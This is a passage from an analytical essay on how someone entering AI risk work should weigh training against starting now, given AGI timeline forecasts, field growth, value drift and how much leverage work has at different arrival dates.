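The hazard can also rise before it falls if a forecaster expects current methods to succeed within several years but not immediately. Kokotajlo's probabilities imply a hazard of about 12% a year until January 2029, 17% during the next presidential term and 11% during the one after. Weitzman's result assumes a constant but unknown rate, so it doesn't rule out this pattern.

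### What forecasters expect in late 2026

Recent forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because people define AGI differently. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal's magazine in October that he expects AGI within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed test of training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

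The investor Nathan Benaich predicts AGI for 2027 in his annual State of AI Report but doesn't define it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this will make the prediction hard to score. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP starts with a demanding definition, under which AI must outdo the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

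The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, forecasts a narrower milestone called the *automated coder*. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group said in August that its forecasts had since become slightly earlier.

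In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may arrive as soon as the following year. At the end of that month, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 after AI produced a series of scientific results, some of which other scientists had not yet checked.

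| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in Croxton | Superintelligent AI | Possibly as soon as 2027 |
| Benaich, according to Lee | AGI, without a definition | 2027 |
| Legg, according to Inc. Russia | AGI | 65% by 2028, up from 50% |
| Hassabis, according to Tom's Guide | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| One member of the AI Futures Project | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
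| Kokotajlo, according to Ord | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| LEAP panel, according to Lee | AI better than top professionals at 90% of non-physical work | Median 2050, assuming it arrives this century |

Company leaders have recently predicted AI progress better than more cautious forecasters, even though they have an interest in making their products sound momentous and Hassabis has said that he used some of his urgent language to get governments and the public to take AI seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress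 than occurred, as did Todd. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

This is a reason to put less weight on 2050, but 18 months is a short record, and predicting the next benchmark score is easier than predicting when AI will change civilisation. The AI Futures Project uses three methods to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, extrapolating from AI's effect on programmers' speed, from company revenue and from the length of tasks AI can complete. It reports that the three give similar answers, which it finds somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views.

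The graduate's bigger problem is that she can't tell from any of these milestones when her own work would stop mattering. An automated coder could eliminate the job that a junior programmer is training for and leave a civil servant's job largely intact. If she treated the 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 as a 60% chance that no useful work would be left, her hazard rate would be about 27% a year, and two years of training would need a multiplier of 1.7. If she used Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, the hazard rate would be about 4.5% a year and the multiplier 1.1. The gap comes partly from real disagreement about the pace of AI and partly from using the wrong milestone.

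Forecasts also change quickly. In December 2025 Hassabis still thought AGI could be five to ten years away. Someone starting a five-year programme should expect her estimate of when AGI will arrive to shift by a year or more in either direction before she finishes.

### Work after the transition, and slowdowns

The calculations so far assume that work is worthless once transformative AI has arrived. Lawsen thought this very unlikely. People may still have to decide who controls AI systems, how to share the wealth they produce and which rights to protect, unless the transition goes so badly that nobody can decide anything.

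Suppose a year of the graduate's work would keep a quarter of its value after the transition. On Kokotajlo's forecast, work done after a six-year delay then has an expected value of 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.63, or 53% of its value today. The multiplier drops from 2.7 to 1.9.

That is correct only if the particular career capital she builds in training still makes her more useful after the transition. If AI has overtaken the skills she learned, she will do the same amount of good afterwards whether she trained or not. That later work then adds equally to both options, so she still needs the 2.7.

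A slowdown in AI development would give someone early in their career more time, but forecasts often leave this possibility out. In August the AI Futures Project said that it had been unclear on this point, and that its forecasts would from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who uses these forecasts to plan a career should therefore add their own estimate of the chance that governments or companies slow development.

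Suppose she sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays everything by five years, and that Kokotajlo's probabilities assume no slowdown. If the slowdown happens, a six-year delay covers only about one year of normal progress, and he gave a 10% chance of arrival within a year. Her chance of finishing in time is then 0.75 × 37% + 0.25 × 90%, or about 50%, which lowers the multiplier to 2.0. Even a fairly unlikely slowdown makes a noticeable difference to a long plan. It matters less for a two-year course, because arrival would probably come after the course ended anyway.

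A later arrival of transformative AI also gives the world more time to change. If it arrives in 2035, Ord expects that different politicians will be in power and that the leading companies and the core technology may have changed. Contacts at today's top AI company could then be worth little. Capital tied to present circumstances loses most of its value in the same worlds where the graduate has most time to use it, so someone preparing for a late date should choose skills and contacts that don't depend on who is ahead now.

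### Growth of the field

Later work could also count for less because more people will be working on AI risk by then. When few people work on a problem, a new person can take on an important task that nobody has started, but as the field grows, the remaining tasks will tend to be less important.

How fast a field's growth lowers the value of a person's later work depends on how quickly extra people become less useful. If the field's total achievement grows with the logarithm of its size, so that each doubling adds the same amount, one more person's contribution is inversely proportional to the field's size, and the discount rate equals the field's growth rate. If achievement grows with the square root of size, the discount rate is half the growth rate. Nobody has measured which is closer for AI safety.

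A commenter objected that Lawsen's 2023 calculation gave equal weight to every year before AGI. The commenter thought the AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year and would still be growing by 10% to 20% or more when the danger arrived. Recruiting people a year earlier brings all the later growth forward by a year, so the field would be larger at the critical time. Research also often has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year can't do what ten people could do in ten. The commenter concluded that a year of work now might be worth three to ten times as much as one in ten years, which implies a discount rate of 11% to 23% a year.

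The 40% figure matches one later count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of 40% a year. The technical workforce grew from 300 to 600, or 26% a year, and the non-technical workforce, in areas such as policy and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500, or 71% a year.

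But some of the apparent growth comes from better counting, because the 2025 list included organisations that the author had missed in 2022. The author's fitted trends for the new list show technical staff growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. The non-technical trend was a straight line, so the field was adding a similar number of non-technical staff each year and their percentage growth was falling.

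*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* assigned each organisation its present staff in every year since its founding, as its author conceded in the comments. For example, it counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began. This makes the early field look too large and the fitted growth rate too low. Readers also complained that the count left out many academics and Chinese groups, and one argued from the pattern of past revisions that the true total could be 50% to 100% higher. But an undercount by a constant proportion wouldn't change the growth rate.

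*AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 essay from someone at the research training programme MATS, puts growth in the number of researchers working in the field at 25% a year and growth in applications for MATS fellowships at 80%. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (March 2026) made a rough estimate from AI companies' staffing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

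Publications have grown much faster. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten major AI conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences also nearly tripled in size, so the number of safety papers rose from roughly 35 to nearly 1,300, more than doubling each year on average. Many of these papers probably come from researchers who moved from neighbouring topics or who now describe similar work as safety, so paper counts are a poor measure of how many people have made reducing AI risk their job.

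The most reasonable estimate seems to be that the number of people working on AI risk grows by 20% to 30% a year, though 40% is possible. At 25% growth, the discount rate for crowding would be about 22% a year if returns are logarithmic, and 11% if achievement is proportional to the square root of the number of people.

Even the lower figure may be too high for senior work. Lawsen replied to the commenter that experienced researchers could become more useful as the field grows, because newcomers need direction. The surge in applications to MATS is consistent with this, since it adds far more people who need supervision than people who can give it. Lawsen also thought that people working just before AGI would understand more clearly what they were dealing with. A reader of the 2025 count estimated that the number of researchers making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If that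 is right, safety work is becoming a smaller share of AI research even as it expands, and there may still be plenty of important tasks in ten years.

### People who leave

The graduate will get little value from ten years of preparation if she stops working on AI risk in the eleventh year. Some people stop because they lose commitment, which people in effective altruism call *value drift*. Others stop because of illness, money or family, or because they conclude that something else matters more.

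The most discouraging data come from *Empirical data on value drift*, a five-year retrospective on 38 people its author knew. Seven of the 16 who had been giving half their income or making an equivalent effort no longer were, and 14 of the 22 at the 10% level had fallen below it. Most of those he spoke to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic, and many had changed after moving from university to work, moving to a new city, marrying or having children.

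Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, compared these figures with five other samples and became more optimistic. He counted people as having dropped out only if they had both left the movement and stopped doing work it considers high-impact. By that definition, perhaps two of the 16 most committed donors had dropped out. About ten of the 69 people at a 2014 weekend retreat had dropped out six years later, but only one of the 24 speakers had. Among people who took the movement's annual survey, he inferred a much higher loss of about 40% in four years.

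Todd then estimated the chance that a person becomes less involved over five years:

- 10% for people who are highly engaged and have close social ties to the movement, or about 2% a year
- 20% for the 2,000 or so most engaged people, or 4.5% a year
- 30% for enthusiasts without many social ties, or 7% a year
- 40% for people who have pledged to donate but are otherwise not very involved, or 10% a year

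He expects the rate for the following five years to be 50% to 75% as high, because the people most likely to leave do so early. By his estimates, someone in the most engaged group has about a 70% chance of staying for a whole career and would spend around 30 of 40 years on such work.

Todd warned that these estimates were not especially robust. The samples were small, and he and his colleagues judged many cases from their own knowledge. He also noted that the movement had never had a major scandal, but in November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was among the movement's largest donors, collapsed amid fraud. The data also cover effective altruists in general, and someone who leaves the movement may well keep working on AI risk.

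A beginner probably belongs nearer the 30% group than the 10% group, because she knows few people in the field. A course full of people who care about AI risk could lower her chance of leaving, while several years at a bank among colleagues who don't could raise it. Anyone comparing the two should use a different discount rate for each.

The rates add up because her later work has its full value only if transformative AI has not arrived, the field has not become crowded and she is still in it. If she takes a hazard of 4.5% a year from Ord's forecast and adds 11% for crowding and 7% for leaving, the total is 22.5%, and she would need a multiplier of 1.57 for two years of training and 3.1 for five. With Kokotajlo's initial hazard of 12% instead, the total is 30%, and the multipliers are 1.8 and 4.5. If she keeps Ord's hazard but thinks crowding won't matter, the total is 11.5%, and the multipliers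 are 1.26 and 1.8. Her view of crowding therefore changes the multipliers more than the choice between Ord's forecast and Kokotajlo's does, although people argue far more about the forecasts.

These totals are too high for distant years. Growth of 25% a year would turn 1,100 people into about 95,000 in two decades, which is hard to imagine. The chance of leaving also falls with experience. The graduate can use the full rate for a course that ends in two years, but she should use a much lower one for work in the 2040s.

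## Which years matter most for influencing AI

The discount rates so far account for the risk that the graduate's work comes too late, but she may also be able to change much more if transformative AI arrives at one date than at another. *Leverage* is how much a given amount of work changes the outcome if AI arrives at a given date. To value a plan, she multiplies the probability of each arrival date by how much the plan would let her change if AI arrived then, and adds up the results.

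The most likely date can then be the wrong one to plan for. Suppose she sees a 20% chance of arrival in 2029 and a 50% chance of arrival in 2036. If she could do 3 units of good by preparing for 2029 and 1 unit by preparing for 2036, the expected good is 0.6 units for 2029 and 0.5 for 2036. If she could do only 2 units by preparing for 2029, the expected good falls to 0.4 and she should prepare for 2036. A newcomer may be able to do much less good than an expert by preparing for the early date, so the two could agree on every probability and still be right to plan for different dates.

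### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked which kinds of work are most valuable early and which late. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential.

Ord's reason for waiting is that people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spent ten years making self-improving AI safer might learn afterwards that a different part of AI was the real danger, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

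He also gave four reasons for working early:

- Course setting: if a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more effort.
- Self-improvement: a person who studies at 20 has longer to use what she learns than one who studies at 50.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting people early on could lead to a hundred hours of work by others.
- Serial depth: some research has to happen in stages, and adding people later can't fully replace an early start. Ord was least certain of this one.

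Building career capital is a form of self-improvement, but Ord's use of that category covers only lasting improvements that need little upkeep. Learning to persuade officials probably qualifies, but learning to use this year's AI tools may not.

In 2014, Ord concluded that people should concentrate on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and do more direct research after that. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then about 25 years away. That decade of preparation is now over, and Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, only 12 years away. His reasoning therefore supports more direct work today than it did in 2014.

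The people who ignored this order and went straight into AI work seem to have done well. Todd told 80,000 Hours that those who followed its 2015 or 2016 call to work on AI are now often senior in the main nonprofits, safety teams and governments. He said he almost wishes he had done the same. He was remembering the successes, so his account can't show how the average entrant did. But it suggests that early direct work built a lot of career capital, even if the research soon went out of date. Ord had allowed for this, since he thought early research could be worth doing for its effects on later work.

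### The haste consideration

Two years earlier, *The haste consideration* (Wage, 2012) had made a much stronger claim for acting early. Suppose it takes you two years to persuade one person to do as much good as you would. If you spent the next two years doing that and then did nothing more for others, the world would be at least as well off as if you had done nothing for two years and then worked on its problems until you retired, because the person you recruited would do that work for you.

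In a post that 80,000 Hours published, Wage inferred that the next two years could matter more than all the years after them. He warned that several years of study with no altruistic work are a major drawback in a career.

His argument amounts to a very high discount rate. If one committed person becomes two every two years, the number grows by 41% a year, as the formula in Reducing Suffering's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* implies. A two-year course would then need a multiplier of 2 to break even, and a five-year course would need 5.7.

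Growth at that speed can't continue for long. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years after Wage's post, put the effective altruism movement's growth at more than 50% a year around 2010 and about 10% by 2018 to 2020. At 10% growth, the multiplier for two years is 1.21. Once a movement has reached most of the people likely to join, recruiting someone early only helps it reach its full size sooner. Recruiting also gets harder for each recruiter, who starts with close friends and then has to approach less interested people. The same post suggests that some students should spend about one full-time month on recruitment and others about a year, and that the strongest students may do better to prepare for academic or policy careers.

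This rebuttal is less convincing if transformative AI comes soon. A field that grows by 20% to 30% a year may not level off before 2030, so a person who joins early and recruits others could still make it larger when it matters. But those recruits would have to become useful by then, and a first-year undergraduate persuaded in 2027 might not.

### Why an unlikely early date can deserve more work

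Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out a further reason for early direct work, which Ord added to his paper as a postscript. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so one more person's work matters more. Ord noted that this effect could be large.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He compared AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with AI arriving "later", 20 to 70 years away. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it should rise by about the same amount each time the total work on it doubles. One more unit of work is then worth 1/x, where x is all the work people will have done by the deadline. This gives:

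value of work for "soon" ÷ value of work for "later" = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work by the later date ÷ total work by the early date)

Relevance measures how well today's work fits the problem people will eventually face. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and their medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely as late AI, but on these figures extra work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at late AI.

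The third input affects the result most. Five people's estimates of it ranged from 1.4 to 30, which gives ratios from about 0.5 to about 10. Cotton-Barratt also tried a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later. He replaced relevance and future work with the amount of work already done on each problem. The ratio became 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so in this model work aimed at the later period is about one and a half times as valuable.

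He expected the truth to lie between the models and drew only a weak conclusion, that the field should pay more attention to early arrival. His "soon" period ended in 2035, and much of today's dispute is about dates within that period. The formula can still be used to compare 2028 with 2034, but his colleagues' numbers don't apply to that comparison.

### The case for planning around short timelines

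A reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines* sets out the modern version of the case. The commenter agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should focus on short timelines. He put the chance of AI fully automating AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, so he considered early arrival fairly likely as well as important. His argument also has four premises about leverage and transfer, and a person could accept some of them without the others.

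Cotton-Barratt points out that fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI comes soon, which is one reason to think each person's work would matter more in that case. But if AI comes later, the people already concerned will have had more time to build up money, staff and knowledge. A new recruit might also contribute less while the field is short of experienced people, because she needs someone to supervise her. The argument that work matters more if AI comes soon is therefore strongest for someone who can already work independently.

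The commenter also thinks that early arrival is more dangerous, and that most work does more good in more dangerous worlds. The second claim is true only up to a point, because the same effort changes little when disaster is nearly certain. Suppose a piece of work cuts the odds of disaster by a tenth. A 50% risk would fall by about 2.6 percentage points, but a 90% risk would fall by only about 1 point, nearly the same as a 10% risk. The claim therefore holds if early arrival raises the risk from 20% to 40%, but not if it raises the risk from 50% to 90%.

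His third premise is that work for a near date has a clearer target. The graduate can predict which companies and officials would matter in 2028 better than she can for 2040. The commenter adds that people think more practically about events that are close. This answers Ord's worry about nearsightedness, but the graduate may still not have time to do what is needed. For example, she might know exactly which treaty would help and have no chance of getting governments to agree to it by 2028.

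Finally, he expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, but thinks work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if it arrives sooner. Methods for testing today's models may help with later ones, whereas running for a junior political office and rising from there produces little by 2028. One reader objected that Anthropic and other companies had used the belief that AI was coming soon to justify building more capable systems themselves. Cotton-Barratt had worried that people who seem sure of an early date may lose credibility and find it harder to get attention after that date passes.

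For a newcomer, this last premise is the weakest. A senior researcher who spends 2027 on an urgent project still has her skills and reputation in 2030, but a student who quits a degree a year before finishing may lose most of its value as a credential, and going back later could be expensive. The student loses little by doing urgent work only if it also trains her or she can return to her studies afterwards.

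### Counting neglectedness twice

People use "neglectedness" for two different comparisons, one between calendar years and one between scenarios for when AI arrives. Work on AI risk is more neglected in 2027 than in 2032 because fewer people are doing it. It is also more neglected if AI arrives in 2029 than if it arrives in 2035, because less work will have been done before it arrives. Both differences result from the growth of the field, so a person who adjusts her plan for each separately can count that growth twice.

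Suppose the graduate thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 2029 or 2035, and that people will have done 5,000 years of work on AI safety by the earlier date or 20,000 by the later one. If an extra year of work is worth 1 in the later case, then by Cotton-Barratt's rule it is worth 4 in the early case. A year of work in 2027 helps in both cases, so its expected value is ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5. A year of work in 2032 helps only in the later case, so its expected value is ½ × 1 = 0.5. The graduate's work in 2032 would therefore have to be five times as productive to match a year of work in 2027. A factor of 2 comes from the chance that AI arrives before 2032, and a factor of 2.5 comes from AI safety being more neglected in the early case.

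If she then applied the 22% yearly discount for crowding from the previous section, the multiplier would rise to 15, even though she has learned nothing new about the field. If AI arrives in 2035, her work in 2027 counts toward the same total of 20,000 years of work as her work in 2032, and has the same value in Cotton-Barratt's model.

The calendar-year discount suits work that someone else will soon do if she doesn't, such as writing the first proposal for a new law, while the scenario approach suits research that accumulates until the deadline. She can use whichever fits her work better, or apply each in part, but she shouldn't apply both in full.

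The premises about danger and neglectedness also overlap, since early arrival is more dangerous partly because fewer people will have worked on safety. Someone who raises her estimate of leverage for both reasons should check that the extra danger also has another cause, such as AI improving too quickly for institutions to respond.

### The value of the future that people save

Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is better. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor argued that debates about timelines had neglected this. They published the note as rough work and did not account for how likely each timeline is, so readers have to multiply the results by their own probabilities.

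They considered three dates by which AI might fully automate its own research and development. If this happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds transformative AI, in a world much like the present one. Progress then speeds up abruptly, no binding international agreements are in place, and people worried about safety can't spend most of their money in time.

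By 2035, society will have had almost a decade to get used to AI at today's level. The United States is still more likely to lead, but China could be ahead, and new companies or a government project may have overtaken today's firms. In the 2045 scenario, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. AI probably improves more gradually once it automates research, and people may have a long time to put large numbers of human-level AI workers on safety problems.

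MacAskill and Taylor then separated two ways of doing good:

- Takeover impact = reduction in the chance of an AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover
- Trajectory impact = improvement in the value of a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

To estimate the value of a future without takeover, they each guessed the probabilities of getting past four obstacles. The probabilities in each row assume success in the rows above.

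| Obstacle avoided, Taylor's estimate / MacAskill's | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| War, pandemic or another catastrophe ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Too few people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People settle on bad values, or can't reconcile different ones | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
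| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On Taylor's numbers, the future is worth 29% more if research automation comes in 2035 instead of 2027, and on MacAskill's it is worth 54% more, which they summarise as 30% to 50%. The main problem with 2027 is that a sudden jump in AI's abilities could let a small group seize power. The main problem with 2045 is the greater influence they expect authoritarian governments, particularly China's, to have by then. (Taylor's four estimates for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which makes her gap between 2035 and 2045 somewhat smaller than the note reports.)

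MacAskill's estimate of the future's value if AI arrives in 2027 is only about a fifth of Taylor's, mostly because he is far more doubtful that people with good enough values will be in charge. This gap matters little for choosing which date to work on, since that depends only on the ratio between the values for different dates. But both made up their inputs after thinking about the issues. Taylor calls most of hers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure of his for the last obstacle. They initially expected the future to be better the later AI arrived, and they say that estimates made on a different day could easily have put 2027 first. A 30% to 50% difference between such numbers is therefore weak evidence.

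The method for comparing the dates is more useful than the numbers. If a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she'd need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. If she also thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, she'd need to cut it by twice as much, between 2.6 and 3.1 points.

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately pass the first of these tests, and advise them to focus on shorter timelines. They advise funders to focus on years closer to 2035, because money is hard to spend well quickly. A new organisation has to hire and train people before it can use a large grant. Slower progress might also let funders pay for large numbers of AI workers.

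People trying to improve the future's quality, for example by preventing coups or protecting public debate, should tentatively focus on 2045. Their work achieves nothing if AI takes over, and MacAskill and Taylor think the world is more likely to avoid that if it has longer to prepare. MacAskill and Taylor couldn't decide whether these people could improve the future more or less at later dates. They would have more knowledge and resources, but probably less influence over the companies or governments building AI. The commenter who favours short timelines calls this kind of work the best argument against his view, though he doubts that it deserves a large share of effort or that it has more leverage on long timelines.

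MacAskill and Taylor advise experienced people to focus on shorter timelines, but their argument depends on skills the graduate doesn't have yet. If she took her two-year master's, she would miss the 2027 scenario. Even if she started work as a junior researcher instead, she would have only about a year to learn the job and affect the result.

### Rising ability and falling leverage

Todd builds his advice to young people around this problem. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and reach AGI between 2028 and 2030. In the middle one, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay that automation until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop improving and AI plateaus, perhaps for decades.

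A young person's ability to help rises over this period, while the leverage of work on AI falls as more people take it up. The table illustrates both changes with made-up numbers. Each weight is probability × leverage × ability.

| Scenario | Probability | Leverage | Graduate's ability | Graduate's weight | Senior official's ability | Official's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 25% | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 |
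| Early 2030s | 35% | 0.5 | 3 | 0.53 | 12 | 2.1 |
| Long plateau | 40% | 0.1 | 10 | 0.40 | 12 | 0.48 |

The graduate and the official agree about when AI will arrive and how much leverage work has at each date. Even so, the graduate does the most good by preparing for the early 2030s, and the official by preparing for the shortest scenario. This is why Todd advises young and established people differently.

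If every arrival year is equally likely, the best year for someone to aim for is the one where her ability is growing as fast, in percentage terms, as leverage is falling. If leverage falls by about 20% a year, she should aim for the year when her growth in ability slows to about that rate. A fast learner whose progress soon levels off should therefore aim earlier than someone who improves steadily for a decade. Todd says the best year is where the ability and leverage curves cross, but that can't be quite right, because the two have different units and rescaling either curve would move the crossing.

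She can't decide whether to study from these weights alone, because a job would also prepare her for later scenarios. Suppose studying first would give her the abilities in the table, except in the shortest scenario, where she'd be no use. That plan is worth 0.53 + 0.40, or about 0.93. Starting work at once and reaching abilities of 1, 2 and 6 would be worth 0.84. If the job taught her enough to reach 2.5 in the early 2030s, the plans would be about equal. So a small difference in how much she learns at work can determine which plan is better.

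### Testing the factor of 10 to 100

Todd's argument depends on ability growing quickly. His main example is the official who, after ten years, has perhaps 10 or 100 times a new graduate's influence. A person would have to improve by 26% a year to reach 10 times in a decade, and by 58% a year to reach 100 times. At the rates of earnings growth given earlier, an average American's pay rises by only about 50% between the ages of 22 and 32.

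Pay is a poor measure of influence in government, where a minister's adviser may earn little more than an official whom nobody consults. It seems believable that getting close to a major decision could multiply a graduate's influence by 10, and 100 isn't absurd if she would otherwise have had almost none. But suppose she has only a 10% chance of an influential post and would otherwise end up with twice her current influence. If the post multiplies her influence by 10, her expected influence is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8 times what it is now. If the post multiplies it by 100, the figure is 11.8.

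On Kokotajlo's forecast, work delayed by ten years keeps only about 24% of its value, so she would need a multiplier of 4.2 if she did nothing useful during those years. If leverage also halved in that time, she would need 8.3. In both cases, the gamble is worth taking for someone who believes the factor is 100, but not for someone who believes it is 10. In practice, a junior official does some useful work, which lowers the multiplier she needs.

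She'd also have improved in the think-tank job. If ten years there would make her three times as useful as she is now, the senior post would make her 3.3 or 33 times as useful as the think-tank job would, not 10 or 100 times. Todd's raw figure can help her choose which scenario to prepare for, but she should use the smaller figure to choose between careers.

### Brief openings in policy

An August 2026 essay on policy careers rejects the idea that influence grows with seniority. Its author expects AI to be able to fully automate AI research in around four years, with roughly a 10% chance of this within one year. He thinks a few short periods in the next one to four years could account for most of a person's lifetime impact, and that nobody can predict when those periods will come. On this view, it makes very little sense to spend six years on a doctorate before doing any useful work.

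He compares the situation to March 2020, when governments had to respond to COVID-19 within weeks. Some of the people who influenced the response had spent years preparing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were in the right place and acted quickly. He notes that policymakers in August were discussing AI proposals that would have seemed laughable four months earlier. He recommends doing useful policy work now while keeping the contacts and freedom to respond when an opening comes.

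He also disputes that beginners need ten years. Some questions in AI policy are narrow enough that a person can read nearly everything about them in a few months. He has seen many people go from knowing very little about a narrow subject to being among its top experts within 12 months. If such progress is common, the graduate's ability rises steeply in the first year and more slowly afterwards, which favours aiming for an early date.

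He doesn't say how many people tried this and failed, so the graduate can't tell how likely she is to succeed. Becoming an expert also wouldn't necessarily give her authority. In an emergency, a minister may call the person who wrote the best paper on a subject, but is more likely to rely on officials they already work with, many of whom took years to reach those positions. March 2020 therefore supports both developing expertise and working towards a position in government.

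Training isn't necessarily a worse choice when impact comes in bursts. If one important opening will come in the next four years, and every month is equally likely, someone who takes a two-year course now has a 50% chance of missing it. To break even, the course must double the impact she has afterward, the same as if her impact were spread evenly over the four years. Training is harder to justify if the opening is more likely to come in the first two years, and easier if governments make their largest decisions near the end.

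She would also lose less by taking the course if she could interrupt it when an opening came. She could do that only if she already knew the subject and the people handling it, and a student with no previous policy work might know neither.

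## A two-year degree compared with starting work at once

Trevor Levin considers a choice much like the graduate's in *Timelines to what?* (2026), a June post on Multiplier, the newsletter of the funder Coefficient Giving. Someone can take an entry-level policy job now, or first do a master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. Levin assumes that the degree would make her 40% more useful in each later year than if she had gone straight into the job. He also assumes that this advantage ends after 2036, when the rest of her CV will matter more, and that her yearly impact otherwise stays the same. He counts no impact from her time as a student.

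He calls this a dramatic oversimplification, but it is still a useful example because the same degree can come out equal to, better than or worse than starting work at once, depending on how he scores it.

### Scoring the degree by date

Levin begins by treating the median date for transformative AI as a deadline. With a median at the end of 2033, she has seven useful years if she starts at once and five if she studies first. To break even, the degree must multiply her yearly impact by 7/5, or 1.4. Moving the median one year earlier would raise this multiplier to 6/4, or 1.5, and moving it one year later would lower it to 8/6, or 1.33.

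In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney finds the reasons to focus on short timelines slightly stronger than the reasons against, and suggests planning for a date earlier than the median, at roughly the 30th percentile. This may help someone decide what kind of project to favour, but it gives extreme answers when used as a deadline for a degree. Levin relies on forecasts by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who gives about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. On those forecasts, the 30th percentile falls around March 2029, three months after the course ends, so the student would need a multiplier of about 9. Delaney accepts that in theory people should weigh every possible date by its likelihood.

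Levin does this next, using four-year periods that roughly match presidential terms. He finds that the degree is barely better, so its break-even multiplier must be slightly below 1.4. Other forecasts give similar multipliers if her work counts until transformative AI arrives or 2036 ends, whichever comes first. Kokotajlo's odds by presidential term, from Ord's *Broad Timelines*, give about 1.5, and Ord's own one-in-five chance of arrival within five years gives about 1.3.

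A spread of dates usually favours training more than a single date does, because a late arrival leaves decades to use it. Levin's 2036 cut-off removes those decades. With a constant hazard and a median of seven years, the required multiplier would be only 1.22 if the degree's advantage never ended. With the cut-off it is 1.40, the same as for the single date.

### Scoring it by when people make the important decisions

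Levin's main objection to all these calculations is that transformative AI is not a deadline. People will make important decisions about AI both before and after any milestone, and have probably made some already. If they avoid disaster, they will still have to decide how to use what AI can do. He therefore asks what share of the important decisions falls in each period.

In conversation, Greenblatt endorsed rough figures for how the importance is spread over time: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. These dates are noticeably later than his forecasts of AI capabilities. He thinks AI will more likely than not have automated AI research by the end of 2032, but he places only 40% of the importance before then.

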